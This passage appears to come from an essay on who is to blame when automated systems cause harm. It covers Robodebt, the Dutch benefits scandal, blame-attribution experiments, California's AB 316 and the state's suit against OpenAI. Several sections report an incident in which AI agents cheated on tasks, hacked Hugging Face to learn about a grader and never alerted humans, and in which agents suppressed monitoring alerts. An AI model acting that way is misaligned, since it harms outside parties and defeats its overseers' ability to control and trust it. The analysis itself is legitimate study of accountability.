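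Deanna Amato's case was very similar. She worked full-time for half of the financial year and then claimed a student allowance, but the system averaged her pay over the whole year, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. She took the government to court in 2019, and it admitted that the scheme was unlawful.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. The law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length the commission's overview, which compares the scheme with earlier practice. Staff had long used tax data to find about 20,000 suspicious files a year, but an officer examined each one and could ask the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the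 letters to force people to respond online. The scheme went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

### The decisions that kept it going

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. At several points officials or ministers had a reason to stop it.

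- **Late 2014.** Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A policy adviser warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong.
- **February 2015.** Human Services told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, agreed that officials should develop it and work on the necessary changes.
- **March 2015.** The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary. Cabinet approved it.
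- **September 2016.** Human Services launched the full online version without properly evaluating its trials, in which only about 40% of people had made contact. It was soon sending 20,000 notices a week.
- **January 2017.** After weeks of news reports about false debts, and one about a young man's suicide, ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics. Social Services obtained new legal advice that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law or court decision in support.
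- **Early 2017.** The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, asked about the scheme's legality. Social Services first supplied only the new advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 version and falsely explained that Human Services had since changed the process.

The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that Australia's Robodebt scheme complied with the law, and the scheme continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it did not. Commissioner Catherine Holmes described in the preface to the Royal Commission's report (in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023) how far public servants had gone "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

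The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined six people whom Holmes had referred to the Commission. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct but referred neither person for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. It concluded that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

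The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion. Instead, cancelled debts, refunds and compensation have reached about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. That article reports more than 440,000 people affected, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims.

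Most of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern institutions. They would require departments to show Cabinet their legal advice, oblige officials to help the Ombudsman, and improve the training of government lawyers. Only two deal directly with automated decisions. The first is for a consistent legal framework, with a clear way to challenge decisions and published rules and algorithms that independent experts can check. The second is for the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems.

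### What would have prevented the harm

The claim that institutions, not technology, are the real cause of harm is easier to test if we change one thing at a time. We can imagine the same institution with a different technology, then the same technology in a different institution, and ask each time whether the harm would still have happened.

Better software alone could not have fixed Robodebt, because employers did not have to report when in the year they had paid someone. Removing the software would not have been enough either, since in a manual version the department tried in 2015, staff still used the tax figures to raise debts against people who didn't reply. Staff could make the same mistake as the software, but not nearly as often. The department had examined about 20,000 files a year before the online system, and with it sent about that many notices every week. Not every notice produced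 a debt, but by 27 January 2017 the online system had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

A different institution could have prevented the harm. If the two departments had followed the 2014 advice, they would not have raised debts from averages without a change in the law. Obeying the law might not have been enough, because Parliament could in principle have legalised averaging retrospectively, though the Royal Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition.

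So a change to either the institution or the technology would have prevented most of the harm. This makes it hard to single out the "real" cause, since a harm can have several causes and removing any one of them may be enough to prevent it. If a careless smoker drops a cigarette on a flammable sofa, the smoker is at fault, but a rule about sofa foam may still save more lives than a campaign against carelessness. Who deserves the blame is a separate question from what would prevent the next fire.

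The Dutch childcare benefits scandal also involved both institutional failures and technology. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. A small paperwork mistake could cost a family its entire allowance for the year, which often meant a debt of tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this approach until 2019. From 2013, the authority also used a self-learning model to choose which claims staff should check, and the model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

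Officials would still have ruined families over small mistakes without the model, though perhaps different families. A fairer repayment rule would not have made the selection less discriminatory, but few families would have lost so much. The scandal also complicates Chiang's thought experiment, because the Netherlands has a welfare state much like Denmark's, and the harm came from the office that paid out the benefits, which was not run for profit.

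By contrast, a change in either the company or the technology would probably have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. OpenAI could have been more careful and run its monitors on the tests, or the agents could have given up when a task proved impossible, which would probably have been enough even at a company that never checked on them.

| Case | Same institution, different technology | Same technology, different institution |
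|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Staff raise false debts by hand, but far fewer | Officials follow the 2014 advice and raise no debts from averages alone |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials still demand whole allowances back, perhaps from other families | Few families face ruin, but checks still fall unfairly on foreigners |
| Hugging Face | Agents stop when a task is impossible, and no attack happens | Staff probably receive an alert in time to prevent the breach |

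In the two welfare cases, officials made the demands that hurt people, and the software helped them make those demands faster or choose whom to pursue. Nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. The company's failings explain why nobody stopped the agents in time, but we have to study the agents to find out why they attacked.

Someone who holds the institutional view can correctly reply that OpenAI also trained the agents, and that its training reinforced their cheating. This makes the company more responsible. But OpenAI could not fix the training without finding out which parts of it had produced the behaviour, which is the kind of question misalignment researchers study.

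Institutions also need to be more careful as their AI systems become more capable, because the same carelessness becomes more dangerous. A company as inattentive as OpenAI was that month could have run its old boat-racing program for years without the program breaking into anyone's servers.

A case from 2025 suggests that institutions can be the cause of harm. Farrell and Shalizi describe a conversation one of them had with someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to shrink the US government, shortly after Donald Trump's re-election. When asked whether dismissing large numbers of experts would endanger national security, this person said it would not matter, because AI would match human abilities in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. Any damage from dismissals made on those grounds came from people acting on a forecast, not from anything an AI system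 had done, and improving the technology would not have prevented it.

### The human frailty argument

Some critics go further and say that AI is dangerous only through human failings, so those failings are what to work on. This is the human frailty argument. The failings include ignorance, bias, greed and recklessness, in groups as well as individuals, and they can affect how people design, use or regulate AI. Swoboda and colleagues, who reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles and expert comments, set it out roughly like this:

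1. AI can pose an existential risk only if some human failing contributes to it.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant failings.
3. Therefore people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. Those failings are worth reducing anyway, for reasons that have nothing to do with existential risk.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios involving superintelligence or an AI takeover.

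There is therefore little need to spend significant resources on such scenarios. Step 4 is surely right. Australia needs honest advice to Cabinet whether or not superintelligence arrives.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first step. Several research groups, each acting sensibly, might separately publish results that are dangerous only in combination. AI systems might also contribute to a discovery, so that no person made all the decisions behind it. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is itself a human failing, and so is carelessly delegating research to AI.

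That answer saves the first step but makes it trivially true, since anyone who traces a technological disaster back far enough will find a person who could have acted differently. The first step then gives no practical guidance, because "reduce human failings" is not useful advice about AI, or about bridges, until someone names the failings.

Identifying these institutional failings often requires the research that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. OpenAI's leaders failed to understand the early signs of trouble before the July attack. That was certainly a human failing, but the remedy was to learn how agents behave when they get around restrictions and to make sure the people in charge knew it. Swoboda and colleagues argue more generally, against step 5, that people may have to study disaster scenarios to discover which failings matter most. They add that nobody has shown why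 society cannot work on both.

Step 2 is weaker than it first appears, because a failing can contribute to every disaster of a certain kind and still be impossible to eliminate. Railways train their drivers well, but they also install automatic brakes, because no amount of training will stop every driver from missing a signal. Changing the machine is sometimes the easiest way to deal with a human weakness. Swoboda and colleagues also worry that people may be unable to overcome their limitations well enough to oversee very advanced AI. They point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, assess the danger so differently that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

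They also object that people may not be able to learn from their mistakes with AI the way they do with most technologies. Australia could refund the money it had taken, but humanity might get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence. This objection matters only if superintelligence is a real possibility, and the human frailty argument includes no claim about whether it is.

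Better monitoring, clearer responsibility and more honest reporting would reduce many serious risks from AI, as Swoboda and colleagues accept. Someone could reasonably want to fund these measures first. The argument fails only when people use it to claim that research on loss of control is unnecessary.

### What uncontrolled corporations are evidence of

People who worry about AI can reply that the comparison with markets and corporations supports their concern. If people have already built powerful systems that produce results almost nobody wants, and have struggled to correct them, then humanity has a poor record of controlling what it creates, and a new system that worked faster would be a reason for more worry.

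Farrell concedes a good deal to this reply. He writes that AI will not overturn us "any more (or any less) than markets, bureaucracy and democracy have already". He means this to calm readers who fear a robot uprising, but "or any less" should trouble them, because a technology no worse than bureaucracy could still be catastrophic. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of Maoist China, where provincial officials exaggerated harvests. The central government took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

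The comparison can also help people who want to make AI safer. In *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, Danzig treats all three as inventions that handle information by reducing reality to narrow inputs, such as prices or entries on a form. He draws lessons about machines from experience with bureaucracies and markets.

However, the reply proves less than some of its proponents would like. In two centuries, corporations and bureaucracies have done enormous damage without ending humanity, and people have repeatedly managed to reform them. That history is decent evidence that people will respond slowly to dangerous AI, especially when someone is making money from it, but not that AI systems will become capable enough to escape control or that they will try. Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to regard large models as future self-motivated agents. They wrote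 that before the July attack, when Hugging Face had to lock out AI agents even though the agents may have had no motives of their own in any deep sense.

The comparison is least reassuring on how people regained control of the older systems. Robodebt ended because people objected. Lawyers put their doubts in writing, recipients complained to newspapers, and Amato went to court. After a change of government, a Royal Commission could question the officials involved. It took years because many officials had kept quiet, but enough people inside and outside the government were able to object. A department that ran on AI agents would have fewer such people. In the transcripts that investigators examined after the July attack, no agent alerted a human.

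Changing who owns AI companies would not necessarily help. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (Schneier on Security, 2026) recall that the founders of OpenAI, and later Anthropic, were AI developers who feared what unrestrained companies such as Google would do with the technology. Yet OpenAI's carelessness helped cause the July attack. Schneier and Sanders want the United States to nationalise both companies if the markets reject them. This would free the companies from shareholders, but Robodebt and the Dutch scandal both took place in government departments, which have no shareholders.

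## How blame moves between machines, companies and users

After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers noticed that its larger rival Lufthansa was charging much more. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies "can't hide behind algorithms" (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, *Hiding Behind Machines*, 2021).

Some critics fear that warnings about loss of control make it easier for companies to avoid blame. Few people sympathise with an airline whose software raised its fares, but a company whose AI agent has "gone rogue" can present itself as another victim. The fear is justified only if people blame the company less when they blame the AI system, and if courts then let the company benefit from that shift in blame.

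### The word "rogue"

In *The 'War Games' Problem*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, a scholar of technology law argues that only humans go rogue. The title refers to the 1983 film *War Games*, in which a teenager starts what he thinks is a video game on a military computer that can launch America's missiles. The scholar objects to calling AI "rogue" mainly because the word makes companies seem helpless. The scholar argues that computer scientists have known for decades that software with a fixed objective may try every option open to it, so a company that sets no limits should not be surprised by the result.

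Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made a similar criticism in November 2026 when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses journalists and OpenAI of evoking "science fiction fantasies" about rogue systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI had spoken of dangerous actions "that no human directed", but said in the same sentence that agents can take such actions when they lack proper safeguards. That sounds more like an admission than an excuse.

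People who say an AI "went rogue" don't necessarily excuse the company that made it. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) uses the phrase for OpenAI's agents while reporting the state's lawsuit against the company. McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* describes an unlikely coalition that wants AI companies to be legally responsible when that happens.

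Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether wording changes whom people hold responsible. They analysed answers from 122 American students who had read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. The story had two versions that differed only in wording. One made the AI the subject of active sentences, and the other presented it as an instrument. The students rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

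The average ratings did not differ between the two versions. In a statistical model that also included each student's experience with AI, students did hold the company less responsible when the AI was the actor, but the result was only just statistically significant. This effect was stronger among students with more experience. Across both versions, the average responsibility rating was 70 for the company, 49 for the AI and 43 for the patients. Describing an AI system as an agent may slightly reduce how responsible people hold its maker, though a loaded word such as "rogue" might have a larger effect than a change of grammar.

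### Nobody's fault, or the nearest person's

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible only for what they could control or foresee. The makers of a machine that learns cannot fully predict what it will do, and its users usually understand it even less. When such a machine causes harm, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

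*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which a bank's AI model and a loan officer have together been rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. Everyone involved gives an account that could be true. The officer says she followed the procedure, the supplier says the model only made recommendations, and the bank's compliance staff say they cannot find any single action that caused the harm.

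The gap is narrower than it looks, because people at the bank decided whether to use the model and how to check it. Killoran and Park (2026) note in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that people in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace a failure completely either, but they still attach responsibility to decisions about design, use and oversight. A real gap remains when a company has taken every reasonable precaution and its system does something nobody could have expected.

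The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried instead that the wrong person would take the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. At the bank, that person would be the loan officer.

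Companies may therefore prefer to say that a person made the decision. Families of dead patients are suing the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm, nH Predict, to refuse care that doctors had approved, even though it knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time. According to Killoran and Park, UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. This defence is the reverse of claiming that a machine went rogue. It is fair if the reviewers judged each case, but if they mostly approved what the algorithm suggested, they were a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the algorithm's decisions.

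Killoran and Park think a machine cannot be morally responsible, but they do not want institutions to dismiss people who blame the AI. A patient who says "I couldn't change what it decided" has misplaced the blame but identified a real problem, because the insurer or hospital left nobody with the power to overrule the software. An investigator could start from that complaint and find out who set up the system that way.

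### Whom people blame when an AI system commits a crime

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants, all about bank account hacking. In the first, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system chooses to do it by hacking. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. The next two experiments varied who made which decision, and swapped the roles of person and machine.

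| What happens in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the person |
|---|---|---|
| A person orders the hacking and the AI carries it out | 47 | 87 |
| A person asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides to seek power and chooses hacking | 73 | 49 |
| The AI orders the hacking and a person carries it out | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asks for money and a person chooses hacking | 26 | 94 |

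An AI system that set out to gain power on its own initiative received no more blame than one that chose a criminal way to carry out a harmless request. Participants seem to have cared mostly about who chose the crime. They also blamed people more than machines. A person who chose hacking scored 94 for blame, 20 points more than an AI that made the same choice.

These stories leave out the company that built the AI, so they cannot show whether it would escape blame. Carro and Lagnado added the company in their fourth experiment. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the company had skipped the tests. Participants saw the company as a major cause of the outcome in both versions, and they judged skipping the tests about as severely as ignoring the results. However, the user was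 a criminal only in the first version, which may also have affected their judgments.

Adding the developer hardly changed what participants thought of the AI, but it lowered their ratings of the user. The drop was clearest for the user who had only asked for money, even though this user had now also left the system running unsupervised. The fifth experiment added no new person or company, but blame for the user who had only asked for money still fell from 50 to 28 when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted.

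Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI heavily and still held the developer responsible, while the user was blamed less when another party was involved. This conflicts with the simple claim about the word "rogue", which treats blame as a fixed quantity, so that blaming the machine more means blaming its maker less. The result is partly due to the method, because participants rated each party on a separate scale and could give all of them high blame ratings, whereas a jury often has to divide 100% of the fault.

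### When the human gets more of the blame

Feier and colleagues, who told the Lufthansa story, looked for the same excuse in a laboratory experiment with real money. They had 149 people at a German university solve logic puzzles. Each person then decided whether their own work or a stand-in's would determine a third person's pay. The stand-in was another human for some participants and, for the rest, an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the humans did. The people whose pay was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's earnings by up to €4.

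When the answer turned out wrong, they paid a decision-maker who had relied on the algorithm about 44 cents more than one who had made the mistake personally. For relying on another human, the difference was only about 10 cents and could easily have been due to chance. Relying on the algorithm was therefore a small excuse, though Feier and colleagues did not test whether the 44 cents differed reliably from the 10. Participants did not noticeably exploit this excuse, since the share who delegated to the algorithm (56%) was not significantly different from the share who delegated to a human (46%).

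Nyilasy and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. In four studies with about 1,800 people, something had gone wrong with a bank's lending and it was unclear which of two teammates had caused it. People held a human 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. They did this even when they imagined being that human. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the result to perceived autonomy. People see an AI system as working within limits that others have set, so they assume the human had more freedom to act differently.

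These results can be reconciled. Carro and Lagnado told their participants who had chosen to hack the banks, while nobody in the lending studies knew who had made the mistake. People seem to blame whoever made the bad choice if they know who it was, and to assume that a human was in charge if they don't. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, supports the first part of this explanation. In two of its studies, people put more blame on whoever had broken a rule, whether that was a human or a machine.

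After a real incident, the company usually holds the records that show who did what. The investigators of the July incident could read the agents' transcripts only because OpenAI gave them access. A company that keeps the facts unclear might therefore do better than one that announces its AI went rogue, since an employee or a customer may be blamed instead.

### Where the machine's share goes

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people divide a fixed total of fault. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors for cases in which AI had contributed to accidental harm. Each juror considered two of four cases, which included a voice-cloning scam and the deletion of a business's data. Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Nguyen and colleagues then told jurors that an AI system is not a legal person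 and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

In the first round, 36% of the jurors whose answers passed the attention checks gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One of them assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting the data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since the company had not been directly involved. Critics of the word "rogue" worry about exactly this reasoning. Another juror gave the AI's share to its maker, because somebody had to be held responsible and the AI could not be.

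Blame leakage occurs when fault first assigned to an AI system shifts to its user or the victim instead of the company that deployed it. In one case, an author's private manuscript leaked after an editor used an AI system on it. Three jurors each first assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. In their second verdicts, each handled the AI's 15% differently. The table applies those verdicts to an injury worth $100,000, assuming that the author loses compensation in proportion to the author's own fault and that each defendant pays only for its own share.

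| What the juror did with the AI's 15% | Fault of author / company / editor | Company pays | Editor pays | Author receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12 / 47 / 41 | $47,000 | $41,000 | $88,000 |
| Moved it to the author and the editor | 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 |

The juror in the last row reduced the company's share from 40% to 30%, so the company did better than before the AI was dropped from the case. Compared with the first row, the author loses $15,000 and the company saves $25,000. If the editor has no money, the author collects $30,000 instead of $55,000.

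How common leakage is depends on whether the juror in the middle row divided the blame fairly. If the company ought to take over all of the AI's fault, blame leaked in 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. If it is fair to raise everyone's share in proportion, blame leaked in 27%. The lower figure is reasonable to use because courts often use proportional shares when one wrongdoer cannot pay. Only a quarter of all verdicts had blamed the AI to begin with, so leakage beyond proportional sharing affected about 7% of the verdicts in the experiment.

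Even that may be too high, because the experiment had no comparison group that gave its verdict twice, and some jurors may have changed their minds anyway. Real jurors also deliberate together. But a real verdict form does not list the AI as a party, so nobody can see whether jurors have moved its share of the blame to someone else.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that phrases such as "the AI decided" spread responsibility among developers, deployers and operators until nobody clearly has it. They want people to describe AI systems in less human terms. That is sensible, but it might not stop blame from shifting to the AI, since Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between how much fault jurors gave the AI and how much they thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel.

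The law could do more than a change of vocabulary to hold companies responsible. When an employee causes harm at work, courts can add the employee's share of the fault to the employer's. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer liable for 64%. If courts treated an AI system like an employee, jurors who blamed the system would increase the damages the company owed.

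Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who have been careless with generative AI. The victim could then collect everything the defendants owe from whichever of them can pay. In the bottom row of the table, the author could claim the full $75,000 from the company even if the editor were bankrupt, but could not recover the $15,000 that the juror had shifted onto the author.

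Nguyen and colleagues tested an objection that companies might raise, that jurors would invent fault just to make them pay. They showed jurors how their percentages of fault would translate into payments under several legal rules with sharp thresholds. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold afterwards, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One juror did raise a company's fault from 10% to exactly the 51% that would make it liable for the whole sum, and justified this with an assumption that was not in the story.

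### What California's law forbids

California bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" in civil lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the rule is in section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the office of Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman behind the bill, cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm. The law firm Baker Botts says that some developers had already tried the defence, and calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

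The law is narrow and does not make a company liable for whatever its system does. Claimants still have to show that somebody was at fault, usually under California's ordinary rule that people are liable for injuries they cause through lack of reasonable care. According to AGORA, a collection of AI laws, defendants can still present evidence, including on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A company may not defend itself by blaming the AI, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that the user gave reckless instructions.

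This resembles the second round of Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, in which jurors had to leave the AI out. Only some of the AI's share of the fault then went to the company. AB 316 similarly removes the AI as an excuse but does not assign its share of the blame to anyone else. A company with a careless customer may find that blaming the customer works better than blaming the AI did.

The European Union applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, which means an injured person does not have to prove that the company was negligent. Saying that it did not expect what its product did is therefore a much weaker defence for a company.

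Criminal law leaves companies more room to avoid blame. The main American law against hacking applies to people who break into computers intentionally or knowingly. An opinion piece in Common Dreams points out that nobody can prosecute software and that executives can say they had no idea what it would do. It calls for prosecutors to bring a test case. But Keith reports in *Panel* (2026) that participants at a panel in Washington in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent had done something unlawful. They added that some criminal statutes require only recklessness.

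Matthias's gap is easiest to find in criminal law, since an agent can do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone having had a guilty mind. Civil liability depends mostly on what the company did. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," said Aaron Rieke, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices.

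### The suit over the Hugging Face incident

AB 316 only removes a defence, so Bonta had to sue OpenAI under other laws. The state alleges that the company broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. It also calls the testing a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community. California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

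The state is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of those cases as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. The state could seek far more by counting other violations, such as misleading statements, but court-ordered changes to testing would probably matter most.

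Bonta mainly argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed protections during testing even though it knew its models behaved unpredictably and could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task. Many of the state's points come from OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta pointed to nearly a decade of the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the suit also cites OpenAI's later disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

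OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, since other companies' agents have also broken into outside systems. But the argument can also be used against OpenAI, because if every laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI could have expected it.

The case depends on something close to the rogue AI that Bonta dismisses as science fiction. The complaint refers to OpenAI's "loss of control" and describes models that deceive people and attack others to finish their tasks, which is misalignment. The scholar who objected to the word "rogue" also relied on the old warning about software that pursues a fixed objective. Both use the theory behind the loss-of-control warnings to argue that the company should have known better.

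### Whether a foreseen danger is harder to excuse

A negligence claim generally has to show that the defendant owed others a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury. What counts as reasonable depends heavily on what the defendant could foresee. A dog owner whose gentle pet bites a child has some excuse, but an owner who puts up a "Beware of the dog" sign and then leaves the gate open has very little. By this logic, a company that publicly treats loss of control as a serious risk makes itself easier to sue.

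OpenAI could answer that its warnings were too general. Knowing that AI may one day help with cyberattacks is different from expecting agents to build a message board and break into Hugging Face to learn about a grader. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented", which would help OpenAI's case. But a defendant does not usually have to predict every detail for harm to count as foreseeable, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents using an earlier message board in May. Carro and Lagnado's participants also treated general knowledge as enough. When a user ordered the hacking, they rated the developer as better able than the user to foresee it, although the developer knew only that the system could attack banks.

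A company could also admit the danger and argue that nobody knows how to remove it. If agents will sometimes escape whatever their makers do, an escape alone does not prove carelessness. This is the version of the loss-of-control argument that could seriously weaken liability, because it makes the harm look unavoidable. But a company that believed it could not contain its agents would have to explain why it chose to run tens of thousands of them. OpenAI would also struggle to use this argument about July, since it has calculated that its existing monitors could have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

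Sceptics who call loss of control a fantasy may unintentionally help defendants. AB 316 lets a company argue that nobody could have foreseen what its system did, and that argument is much stronger if experts have publicly said that such things happen only in fiction.

The greater worry about using warnings as evidence is that companies will stop writing them down. A lawyer who reads the complaint against OpenAI might well advise other laboratories to publish and test less. Following that advice would also be risky, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency too, and Carro and Lagnado's participants gave a developer little credit for never having looked for problems. Courts could reduce the temptation by being more lenient with companies that disclose problems promptly, while still holding them responsible for what they knew before the harm occurred.

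## Whether warnings about AI draw public attention from present harms

In June 2023, *Nature* asked people to stop talking about AI doomsday. That same month, Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, complained that a "ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problems that regulation needed to solve. Many critics have since said something similar. This is a claim about cause and effect, and it could be wrong even though it sounds like common sense.

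### What diversion would require

Warnings about extinction draw attention from AI's present harms only if attention is limited and the warnings take up some that would otherwise have gone to those harms. Someone who spends ten minutes reading about rogue AI agents might otherwise have read about facial recognition, or about something unrelated to AI, such as football.

Finally, people must end up less concerned about present harms, or do less about them, than they would have without the warnings. Comparing news coverage before and after a warning doesn't establish this, because coverage of present harms might have changed anyway. Suppose a newspaper runs three stories a month about AI's present harms and one about extinction, then runs five of each after a researcher resigns in alarm. Present harms have fallen from 75% of its AI coverage to 50%, but the number of stories about them has risen.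 A critic could cite the smaller share as evidence of diversion and a defender could cite the extra stories as evidence against it, but neither knows how many stories about present harms the paper would have run if the researcher had kept quiet.

*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes two rival psychological theories of worry. According to the "finite pool of worry", people have limited emotional resources, so a new fear pushes out an old one, while according to "affect generalisation", worry about one danger spreads to others. If affect generalisation is right, an article about AI causing human extinction could also make readers more suspicious of AI in hiring or policing. Worry seems especially likely to spread when both dangers come from the same technology and companies.

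Research on news and public opinion has not settled the matter either. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) proposed that public issues compete for a fixed amount of attention. He tested the idea on three issues and found competition, but also found one issue drawing attention towards another. In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, a study of the American public agenda from 1958 to 2020, Peng and Zhu (2022) still called it an open question whether issues mostly compete or cooperate.

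### Climate change during the pandemic

Covid-19 gave researchers a good chance to see whether a new threat makes people worry less about an old one. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. They asked four questions about how serious climate change was. Answers to three did not change significantly, and the average answer to the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by only 0.10 on a 5-point scale. More respondents thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world (55%) than thought Covid was (33%).

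Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share mentioning "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the six months from March 2020. People talked about climate change less than half as much but still thought it was serious. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found evidence for a finite pool of attention but little for a finite pool of worry. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed, citing research in which worry about climate change did fall during the pandemic or during armed conflicts.

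This partly supports critics of AI warnings, who usually complain about what people discuss, since the amount of public discussion does seem to be limited. But climate change and Covid have separate causes and separate experts, whereas a journalist can cover an escaped AI agent and a biased one in the same article. Britons had also had decades to form opinions about climate change, while opinions about AI are newer and probably easier to change in either direction.

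### What happened after the 2023 warnings

On the whole, public attention to present harms did not fall in the months after the warnings of spring 2023, when any crowding-out should have appeared. People searched Google for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" more often after the warnings than they had between the launch of ChatGPT and the spring, though they searched less for autonomous weapons. Several prominent critics of the industry, including Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster than before.

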